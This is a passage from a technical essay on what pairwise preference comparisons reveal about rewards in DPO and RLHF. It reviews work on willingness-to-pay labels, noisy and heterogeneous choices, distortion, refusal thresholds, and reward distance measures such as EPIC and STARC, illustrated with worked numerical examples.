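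The problem arises only because neither model gives the better response to both prompts. If a third model did, both developers would prefer it, and their comparisons would be enough to find it. A divergence budget or too small a network can rule out such a model. Whitfill and Slocum found signs of such trade-offs when they trained a model with DPO and tracked 100 held-out prompts. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss at the end of training than at the start.

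They also prove that a developer's preferences over all possible models determine the reward up to a shift that can differ between prompts and one multiplier shared by all prompts. These are the same changes that leave the best policy within a budget unchanged. The developer's preferences therefore depend on the ratios between reward differences at different prompts, which ordinal comparisons do not determine.

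### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring how strongly labellers prefer one response to another by asking the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If a dollar is worth the same to them in every comparison, this amount is the reward difference in dollars, and the developer needs no link function. If the amounts are accurate for every pair of responses, maximising the fitted reward selects the most preferred model available.

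Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and from a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The labellers did not pay anything. They reported that stating an amount made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, and the labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, arguing that the scale of the reward is arbitrary. That is true for one labeller, but when a dataset combines several, dividing each one's amounts by a different number changes their relative weights, and the data cannot show which weights are right.

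They then trained a version of DPO, called CDPO, to make differences in implicit reward match the stated amounts. Its mean squared error in predicting held-out amounts was 55.92% lower than that of DPO trained on the choices alone. The amounts therefore contain information that a model can learn. But the test favours CDPO because its training minimises the same squared error.

They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This does not follow, because under the model the noise in each comparison is logistic, but the distribution of amounts also reflects how reward differences vary from pair to pair.

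Three experiments tested whether the amounts lead to better models. In the first, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. A method counted as right if it favoured the model the labeller preferred, or if the labeller was indifferent. CDPO was right in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16.

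The second experiment used a reward model's scores as the true reward to train the language model Mistral-7B. CDPO learned from the exact differences in score, while DPO learned only from which score was higher. CDPO achieved an average reward 50% higher than DPO's. Because the simulated choices had no noise, the experiment could not test whether noisy choices would have given DPO the missing information about the size of the differences.

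The third used the real judgments. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified each improvement as one of substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
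| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the improvements that labellers valued most, as intended. But the evidence is weak, because both methods ranked the preferred response higher barely more often than chance, and only 34% of the time with a larger β.

### What noisy choices add

The impossibility theorem is consistent with Kallus's positive result because the two assume different data. In the theorem, a developer who compares the same two responses again always gives the same answer. Kallus's result assumes random choices, where the better response is chosen more often when the reward difference is larger.

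If the two developers in the proof both choose with some noise, through the same strictly increasing link, their data now differ. The developer who cares more about prompt 1 picks the better response more consistently there than at prompt 2, and the other developer does the opposite. An algorithm can therefore tell them apart. With enough sets of three responses, it can also learn the ratios between reward differences, which it needs to divide a budget.

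Whitfill and Slocum say that their theorem covers DPO and RLHF, but its proof applies to these methods only if the choices are free of noise. One of their two further objections to using choice frequencies is that a typical dataset compares each pair only once, so nobody observes how often each response would win. This makes learning harder but not impossible, since a network can combine evidence from similar prompts.

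The other objection is more serious. Suppose two responses differ only by an obvious spelling error in one of them. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other dangerous medical advice. The better response would win nearly every time in both pairs, although the second difference matters far more.

With a common link, equal win rates mean equal reward differences, so the assumption fits this example only if the two win rates differ slightly. Under a logistic link, people would choose the spelling error about once in 1,100 comparisons if the reward difference were 7, and the dangerous advice about once in 1.2 million if it were 14. No realistic dataset could measure the difference between these rates directly.

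Developers could add intermediate responses, such as medical answers that are vague, incomplete or slightly wrong, so that each response beats the next by a moderate margin, and then sum the reward differences between them. But this works only if the same link function applies to all these comparisons.

That is doubtful for the spelling error. People may agree about it because it is easy to see and nothing else differs, even if it matters little. Bakshi and colleagues' finding that comparisons between related models are unusually decisive supports this doubt. If similar responses produce less noise, a small reward difference can produce a high win rate.

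Wrongly assuming a common link can lead to a worse policy. Suppose half the prompts offer a choice between correct and incorrect spelling, and half between good and dangerous advice. The reference policy produces both responses equally often, and the better one wins 99% of comparisons in both cases. The true reward differences are 1 for spelling and 10 for advice. With a divergence budget of 0.219, the best policy gives dangerous advice on 7% of advice prompts. A developer who assumes a common link infers equal reward differences and divides the budget evenly between the two kinds of prompt. The resulting policy gives dangerous advice on 18% of advice prompts, and its gain in average reward over the reference is about a fifth smaller than the best policy's.

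### Noise that varies

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model in which each prompt has its own amount of noise. Its choice probabilities are

P(A chosen over B) = F((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/q(x))

where F is the logistic link and q(x) is the spread of the noise at prompt x. Multiplying the rewards and the noise at one prompt by 10 leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the ratios between reward differences within a prompt, but not between prompts. A developer who knows that F is logistic still can't tell how to divide an average budget.

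Giving each prompt its own fixed divergence budget would avoid this problem, because the best policy for each prompt would then depend only on ratios within that prompt. But the developer would have to decide in advance, without using the comparisons, how much divergence to allow for spelling and how much for medical advice.

Choices reveal almost nothing but an order if the noise can vary from one comparison to the next. Suppose we know only that its median is always zero, as in the model behind Manski's maximum-score estimator, so that two equally good responses each win half the time. If A beats B 70% of the time, the reward difference could be 1, or it could be 50 with a flatter link. No other comparison has to share that link, so nothing rules out either explanation. As Kallus notes, any index with the right sign in every comparison fits the data.

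The data then say no more about the reward than choices without noise would, which is too little to divide a budget.

An exception is a reward that adds up a few known features with fixed weights. Suppose the reward at every prompt is three times a response's accuracy score plus its style score. Most people would prefer one extra point of accuracy to two of style, but four extra points of style to one of accuracy. The majority switches at three points of style, which reveals the ratio of the weights. With enough varied comparisons, knowing only which response the majority prefers is enough to determine this kind of reward up to its scale, even between prompts. The same reasoning limits Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, whose proof assumes that developers can weigh prompts however they like.

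Learning from signs is slow even in this case. Kallus cites a result that the error in the weights shrinks like n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, so halving it takes eight times the data instead of the usual four. For flexible networks, he doubts that signs can determine the index, because a network can enlarge the reward differences on one topic without reversing any of them. Maximum-score training would still give a policy that is best for some reward with the right signs, which Kallus considers valuable even though that policy may differ from the best one for the true reward.

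### People who disagree

Kallus's model allows people to value responses differently, but their deviations from the shared reward must follow the same distribution in every comparison. Many real disagreements do not fit this pattern. For example, vegetarians and meat-eaters may agree about poems but disagree sharply about recipes.

Suppose 90% of users value response A above response B by 1, while the other 10% value B above A by 20. Under the standard logistic link, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 66% of comparisons. But the average difference is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so B gives users more reward on average. A would also win 66% of comparisons if everyone valued it above B by 0.65, and then A would be the better response. In this example, the win rate doesn't determine the best policy, even though the link is known.

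*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a general argument that DPO is not guaranteed to find the policy with the highest average reward across users. If it did find that policy, one could infer the average reward from it, but anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost as a result. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. The probability that a user prefers one response to another is a logistic function of k times the difference in utility. With k = 5, a user prefers a response with utility 1 to a response with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns. They take the worst case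 of this ratio over all populations of users, with unlimited comparisons.

If each user makes only one comparison, they prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

when the number of responses is large. This is about 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. With k = 5, for example, 20% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. When the special response is compared with another, the minority favours it strongly and the majority opposes it mildly. These effects nearly cancel, so each response wins about half the time, and a slight adjustment to the shares makes the tie exact. The other responses also tie with each other. The special response has an average utility of 0.2, compared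 with 0.08 for the rest, but the data don't show which response it is.

The problem arises because the link is curved. The minority's difference in utility is ten times the majority's, but it moves a user's choice probability only four times as far from 50%. *The Sign Estimator* describes a related bias, in which standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. A link that is linear over the whole range would remove the problem, as it does for votes on single trajectories. Leaving the link unspecified, as Kallus does, cannot help when every comparison is a tie.

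RLHF and DPO, which give the same results in this analysis, do worse than this minimum. Without a divergence budget, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest average win rate, and its distortion is at least about k when k is large. With a budget, its distortion can grow exponentially in k if the comparisons come from a different distribution than the reference policy's responses.

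The table shows an example with k = 5, following Gölz and colleagues' construction.

| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve C. B does slightly better than A against C, so the fitted reward ranks B above A, although A wins 71% of their direct comparisons. If the reference policy almost never produces C, a developer with a budget must choose mainly between A and B. RLHF favours B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's. Matching the comparisons to the reference policy would correct the order here, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the comparisons match the policy.

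An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy within the budget beats on average. It cannot recover the missing information, but it limits the resulting distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that this distortion never exceeds the minimum in the formula, whatever the budget and whichever pairs people compare.

Many answers from the same user would help, because the developer could then estimate that person's utilities. Each extra answer rules out some populations. If each user in the 66% example compared A and B twice, with fresh noise each time, 48% of the divided population would pick A both times, compared with 43% of the population that agrees. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of repeated comparisons per user, two populations can give the same distribution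 of answers and still have opposite rankings of the average utilities.

### Finding out how people differ

A developer may want to know the mix of preferences among users, for example to train a separate model for each group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that binary comparisons do not reveal this mix when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose half of users like formal writing and the other half dislike it equally strongly. If one group picks the formal response with probability p, the other picks it with probability 1 − p, so users split evenly on every comparison, whether the two groups feel strongly or weakly.

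The choices would also be split evenly if nobody cared about formality. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises this ambiguity more generally. Disagreement in binary data may arise because people differ in lasting ways, or because they see no difference between the responses but have to pick one.

Asking each user to choose among three responses can distinguish these cases. Suppose the responses have formality scores of 1, 0 and −1, and a user's reward for a response is b times its score in one group and −b times its score in the other. Users in both groups choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the logistic model extended to several options.

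| Strength of preference b | Formal | In between | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The middle response loses votes as the groups become more opposed. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that the whole distribution of preferences can be identified if infinitely many users each choose once among at least three options. The theorem requires that the reward be a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, that the responses people see not depend on their preferences, and that extreme preferences be rare enough. It also assumes the logistic formula, so it does not cover the case where both the mix of people and the link function are unknown.

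With pairs alone, the developer would need at least as many varied comparisons from each user as the reward has weights. For a realistic reward model, that could be far more than anyone would provide.

They tested the idea with simulated users choosing among phrases from a personality test. Two types of user had exactly opposite preferences, and a third type differed from both. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each user's type and training one policy per type. The table shows how accurately the most suitable policy predicted each type's choices.

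| Method | First type | Opposite type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained well below what DPO achieved when it was given each user's type.

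The best policy can sometimes be identified even when the mix cannot. In the formality example, the two groups' rewards cancel, so every response has the same average reward whatever b is. A developer who cares only about that average has no reason to move away from the reference policy. But the strength of the disagreement matters to a developer who wants a separate model for each group, or a single model that leaves no group much worse off than it would be under its own best policy. When the groups' rewards don't cancel, as in the example with the 10% minority, the policy with the highest average reward can't be identified either.

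### Missing comparisons

Even if everyone shares one reward and one link, the data must cover the responses that the policy can produce. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, but people compare only the first two, so the third could have any reward. With a budget of 0.266, the best policy gives the third response a probability of about 69% if its reward is far above the others, and about 4% if its reward is far below them. A neural network will assign it some reward by extrapolating from similar responses, but the comparisons provide no way to check that guess.

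This failure is usually easier to prevent than the others. Kallus sees no coverage problem if developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the reference policy, because the budget prevents the learned policy from producing anything the reference cannot. A rare response may still be missing from a finite dataset, and developers who use public comparisons of another model's responses don't have this protection.

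### When the best policy is not in the search

Kallus's guarantees also require realizability. Without it, each learner approaches the policy that does best on that learner's own objective, which may not be the policy with the highest reward.

The three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 can show this. Suppose people choose through a logistic link and the search covers only two policies, the first with implicit rewards of 0, 99 and 100, and the second with 0.01, 0 and 1. When both are adjusted to the budget of 0.266, the first loses 0.13 of reward and the second loses 0.04, so the second is better.

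PSPO nevertheless chooses the first policy, whose index values for the three pairs are 1, 99 and 100. An increasing curve can map these values to the correct win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. The second policy puts the two worse responses in the wrong order, so no increasing curve fits its index as well. RSPO also chooses the first policy, because that policy's index sorts the comparisons correctly. OSPO allows any curve, so with unlimited data and an exact regression it can match the win rates equally well with either policy. More comparisons would not lead any of the three learners to favour the better policy.

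Kallus expects the error in such cases to have two parts: the distance between the learned index and the learner's best fit, which shrinks as the data grow, and the distance between that best fit and the true index, which does not. The second part can be larger than necessary, because the policies searched may include one that is closer to the best policy but fits the choices less well. Ruling this out requires the extra condition that a policy's fit worsens in proportion to its distance from the true index. Kallus leaves proving such a guarantee to future work.

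*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar decomposition for models with a fixed number of parameters. It applies when the link is wrong, no reward can explain the choices, or the network cannot represent the true reward. The expected loss of reward is the loss at the best-fitting parameters, plus a term for the variance of the estimates and a smaller remainder. The paper's method reduces the variance by using a second, more flexible model of people's preferences. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its responses were preferred to those of the standard methods 77% to 81% of the time. But the method leaves the loss at the best-fitting parameters unchanged, and collecting more comparisons does not remove it.

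## What cannot be done without the reward

If the comparisons determine the best policy, a developer knows the implicit reward up to one multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate shift for each prompt. This is enough to rank responses to the same prompt and to divide a divergence budget among prompts, but many other uses of a reward depend on the multiplier, the shifts or both.

### What carries over to a new budget or reference policy

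Changing the divergence budget requires no new comparisons, because only β changes in Kallus's closed form. A larger budget means a lower β.

The same implicit reward h can be used with a new reference policy. Suppose three responses have implicit rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the developer switches to a reference model that produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by exp(h/β) and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the new best policy. With a budget of 0.266, β is 2.11 and the policy is (0.294, 0.379, 0.327). The developer must still compute h from the old reference policy, because the ratio of the old learned policy to the new reference would give a different reward.

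The data must also cover the responses the new reference produces. If the old reference produced a response 1% of the time and the new one produces it 30% of the time, the root-mean-square error in the implicit reward could be about 5.5 times larger under the new reference.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, so it needs only the order of the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is optimal for this method. It also shows that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF.

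### Adding helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers often collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then add the two learned rewards. Suppose response A scores 2 higher than B on helpfulness, and B scores 3 higher than A on harmlessness. The sum favours B. If the harmlessness reward is known only up to a multiplier, its difference could equally be 1.5, and the sum would favour A. The shifts don't affect which response the sum favours, because they change the total for every response to a prompt by the same amount.

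Fitting both rewards with a logistic link measures each one only in units of the noise in people's choices, so it doesn't determine how much weight each should get. If people judge harmlessness with half as much noise as helpfulness, the fitted differences in harmlessness will be twice as large as they would be with equal noise, but that doesn't make harmlessness more important. To find the relative weight, the developer could ask people which response they prefer overall when one is more helpful and the other more harmless.

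Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the goal instead. They call a response good on some property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they aim for responses that are good on every property. With the logistic link, the reward for this goal is

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, yᵢ_ref))

where σ is the logistic function and yᵢ_ref is the reference response for property i. Subtracting the reference response's reward removes the unknown shift, which would otherwise affect the result because the logarithm of σ is not a straight line.

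In one example, one response beats both reference responses 90% of the time. Another beats the first reference 45% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The raw logistic rewards add up to about 4.39 for both responses. But if the two judgments are independent, the first response is good on both properties with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45. With a penalty weight of 1, the new reward therefore favours the first by a factor of about 1.8.

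This goal needs win rates against a reference response, which developers can estimate from comparisons even when the link is unknown. A developer could replace σ with the curve that PSPO or OSPO estimates. Choosing the reference responses then replaces choosing the relative weights. As references, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of the reward among 64 sampled responses for helpfulness.

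They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 this way. At every level of divergence, the new reward improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than the plain sum did. One of their measures counts a response as helpful if it beats the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which favours their method because training used the same percentile.

### Refusing when no response is good enough

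Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not show whether a response's reward is above a fixed threshold, so a service cannot use them to decide which prompts to refuse. If the possible answers to a medical question have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and those to a recipe request have rewards of 7, 8 and 9, both prompts produce the same comparisons. A service that should refuse any prompt whose best response has a reward below 5 cannot tell from these comparisons that it should refuse only the medical question.

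A developer who wants a model to refuse whenever refusing is better than answering can include the refusal among the responses that people compare. The ranking then shows whether refusing is better, so the developer does not need to know the absolute level of the reward.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets labellers reject every response. It assigns this option a reward of zero and uses the multinomial logistic model. If two responses have rewards of 1 and −1, 24% of labellers reject both. Lowering both rewards by 2 raises this share to 71%, although the first response still gets 7.4 times as many votes as the second. The share of rejections therefore provides information about the level of the rewards, which ordinary comparisons do not.

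However, that level depends on what people find acceptable at each prompt. People may accept a mediocre joke but reject a fairly good medical answer. A joke and a medical answer that both have a reward of zero are therefore not necessarily equally valuable. A service can use this method to decide when to refuse, but not to compare how well it serves different prompts.

### Finding the prompts that a model serves badly

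Suppose the responses to a recipe request have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the responses to a poem request have rewards of 5, 6 and 7. If a model follows the policy (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) for both, its average reward is 1.575 for recipes and 6.575 for poems. Shifting the poem rewards down by 10 would make the poems look worse than the recipes without changing any comparison between responses to the same prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about measuring prompt difficulty, noting that without common anchors, differences in average reward may reflect only the choice of shifts.

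The developer can still measure how far the model falls short of the best response to each prompt. The shortfall is 0.425 for both, and the unknown multiplier does not affect the ratio of one prompt's shortfall to another's. But a prompt can have a small shortfall because all its responses are equally bad.

The training comparisons do not determine the level a reward model assigns to each prompt, but in practice this level can be informative. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by using reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. It used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models picked responses with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice.

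They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, so the levels of their scores seem to have carried useful information that the training objective did not require. The networks may have learned to predict from the text which prompts tend to get good answers, but nothing guarantees that these predictions will be correct on other prompts.

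Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on rated responses, with and without a term that trained the level directly by matching the average score at each prompt to the average rating. For the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118, even though the model trained without it was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%).

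Implicit rewards lack even this accidental information, because adding the same constant to the true reward of every response to a prompt does not change the best policy or its log-ratios to the reference policy. The highest log-ratio at a prompt depends on how much the responses differ in reward and how likely the reference policy is to produce the best one, not on how good that response is.

Another way to put prompts on one scale is to replace each response's reward with its rank among sampled responses to the same prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank differed between prompts. Ranks are comparable across prompts only in a trivial sense, because every prompt gets the same spread of ranks whether its responses are excellent or useless.

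### Weighing an improvement against its cost

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a trade-off in best-of-N sampling. Drawing more responses raises the expected reward of the best one but takes more computation. The table shows this for a model that produces responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 equally often.

| Responses drawn | Average reward of the best | Gain from the last draw | Gain if all rewards are doubled |
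|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1.790 | 0.123 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 1.864 | 0.074 | 0.148 |

If each extra response costs the equivalent of 0.2 units of reward, the developer should draw three responses under the original rewards and four under the doubled ones. When the link is unknown, the developer cannot tell from comparisons which case holds. To use a cost in dollars, the developer must also know how many dollars a unit of reward is worth, which Whitfill and Slocum's question about willingness to pay is meant to measure.

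A fixed computing budget avoids the problem in the same way as a fixed divergence budget. If the developer can generate an average of three responses per prompt, the best way to divide them among prompts depends only on the ratios between gains. Whether to buy more computation still depends on the units in which the gains are measured.

### Comparing gains between people

Suppose a developer learns a separate reward for each of two users. Ann's reward is higher for A than for B by 1, and Ben's is higher for B than for A by 2, so the sum favours B. But each user's reward has its own unknown multiplier. Dividing Ben's reward by four would make the sum favour A without changing either user's choices.

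Better data about each person would not solve this. Even a person's preferences between all possible lotteries determine their utilities only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant (a result recalled in *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). Ann's preferences fix the ratios between her own utility differences, but not how large those differences are compared with Ben's.

Using the same logistic link for both users would give each a reward scale, but it would confuse consistent choices with strong preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben care equally about a response, but Ben's choices have half as much noise, so that he picks it 88% of the time and she picks it 73%. The fitted reward difference is then 2 for Ben and 1 for Ann, so the developer would give Ben twice the weight because he is more consistent.

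Developers can instead give every user's reward the same range or standard deviation, but then someone with strong feelings about everything counts the same as someone who barely cares. Choosing between such rules is a decision about fairness, and each person's separate comparisons do not determine it. Results about average utility across users, such as those on distortion, assume a common scale.

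### Using a reward in a new environment

A reward can produce the right behaviour in one environment and the wrong behaviour in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system learns a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The system correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

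Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for actions with random outcomes. Suppose a robot can try to cross a bridge or stay where it is for a reward of 0, and the task ends either way. In summer, the robot gets across 90% of the time and otherwise gets stuck. In winter, it gets across 50% of the time. The table compares the true reward with an alternative.

| Reward | Getting across | Getting stuck | Average in summer | Average in winter |
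|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | −15 | 3 | −5 |
| Alternative | 1.25 | 18.75 | 3 | 10 |

In summer, both rewards make crossing worth 3 on average, so data that depend only on this average cannot distinguish them. In winter, the robot should stay put, but a robot trained on the alternative reward would cross.

We find the alternative by solving two equations, one setting its summer average to 3 and the other setting its winter average to any number we choose, here 10. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions cannot be multiples of each other. Theorem 4.2 in Skalse and colleagues applies this argument to every state and action. Wherever the outcome probabilities change, for any average we choose in the new environment, some reward has that average and still fits the old environment perfectly. If the probabilities change everywhere, the learned reward is essentially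 unconstrained in the new environment.

The theorem covers any data one could compute from each action's average future return. This includes demonstrations by an expert who always takes the best action, and by one who takes better actions more often. The theorem would also cover comparisons based on regret, as Knox and colleagues define it for random outcomes, because regret depends on the same averages. It does not cover noisy comparisons of segments by summed reward, since people could then directly compare getting across with getting stuck.

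The result also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depended only on the current state and the action, crossing would have a single reward of 3, with nothing to redistribute between outcomes, and that reward would carry over to the new environment. In this example the reward does depend on the next state, so a developer who assumed otherwise would still expect crossing to earn 3 in winter, when the true average is −5. The theorem does not apply to a single response with nothing after it, because there is no next state.

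### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing reward models number by number would penalise harmless differences in shift and scale. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, removes these differences first. It subtracts averages from the reward in a way that cancels potential shaping, and then computes

distance = √((1 − correlation)/2)

over a chosen distribution of steps. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1. For single responses, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward at each prompt. In the example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, estimates of 0, 1 and 4 have a distance of 0.14, estimates of 0, 99 and 100 a distance of 0.25, and the reversed rewards a distance of 1.

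Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return one loses by optimising the wrong reward, even in an environment with different dynamics. The bound is

16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and grows if the chosen distribution of steps neglects steps that the best policies take. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and K at its minimum, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 3.2 times ‖R‖. Computing EPIC exactly also requires the reward of every possible step, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes is feasible only in small environments.

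Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that EPIC measures the loss against the size of the reward. A loss of 0.9 is minor if the best and worst policies are 100 apart, but almost total if they are 1 apart. Their family of distances, called STARC, uses the environment's dynamics and also ignores the redistribution of reward between outcomes. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, so this loss is small exactly when the distance is small. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

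In the bridge example, this advantage becomes a drawback when the season changes. The two rewards rank all policies identically in summer, so their STARC distance is zero, but in winter they rank the policies in opposite orders. EPIC does not use the outcome probabilities and gives the two rewards a positive distance in either season. A developer who uses STARC should therefore compute it with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used.

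Both distances are designed for choosing policies and can mislead when used for other purposes. For example, subtracting each prompt's average score from a single-response reward produces a new reward at distance zero from the original. But in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, a similar subtraction changed which responses the models selected and lowered the quality of those responses.

### What an implicit reward says about people and models

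A learned reward is only a partial measure of what people value. If the same link applies to every comparison and the data include enough sets of three responses, a developer can say that one improvement is worth twice as much as another. Even then, the developer cannot say that a response is good, that people value recipes more than poems, or that Ben cares more than Ann.

Even the ratios depend on interpreting consistent choices as large differences in value. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses that beat an already good reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With the logistic link, the second response's reward is higher by 2.3, which multiplies its probability relative to the first by ten when β is 1. People would probably see little difference between the two responses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry rewards do not automatically correspond to utilities.

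Implicit rewards can also score new text unreliably. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares them with explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score. On one set of mathematics comparisons, the explicit model ranked 99% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 52%. The paper divides reward differences by their standard deviation before comparing them between models, because the scale of each model's rewards is arbitrary.

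Treating a model's implicit reward as what the model wants is harder to justify. Any policy is the best one for its own implicit reward, however it was trained, if it gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce and to no others. Saying that a model maximises its implicit reward therefore adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

The implicit reward also depends on the reference policy, because it measures how the policy differs from that reference. Suppose the implicit rewards are shifted so that the first response has a reward of 0. Relative to a uniform reference, the policy (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) then has implicit rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Relative to a reference of (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), the same policy has implicit rewards of 0, −0.10 and −0.77. The model produces the third response most often, but reading the implicit rewards as its preferences would suggest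 that this response ranks first in one case and last in the other.
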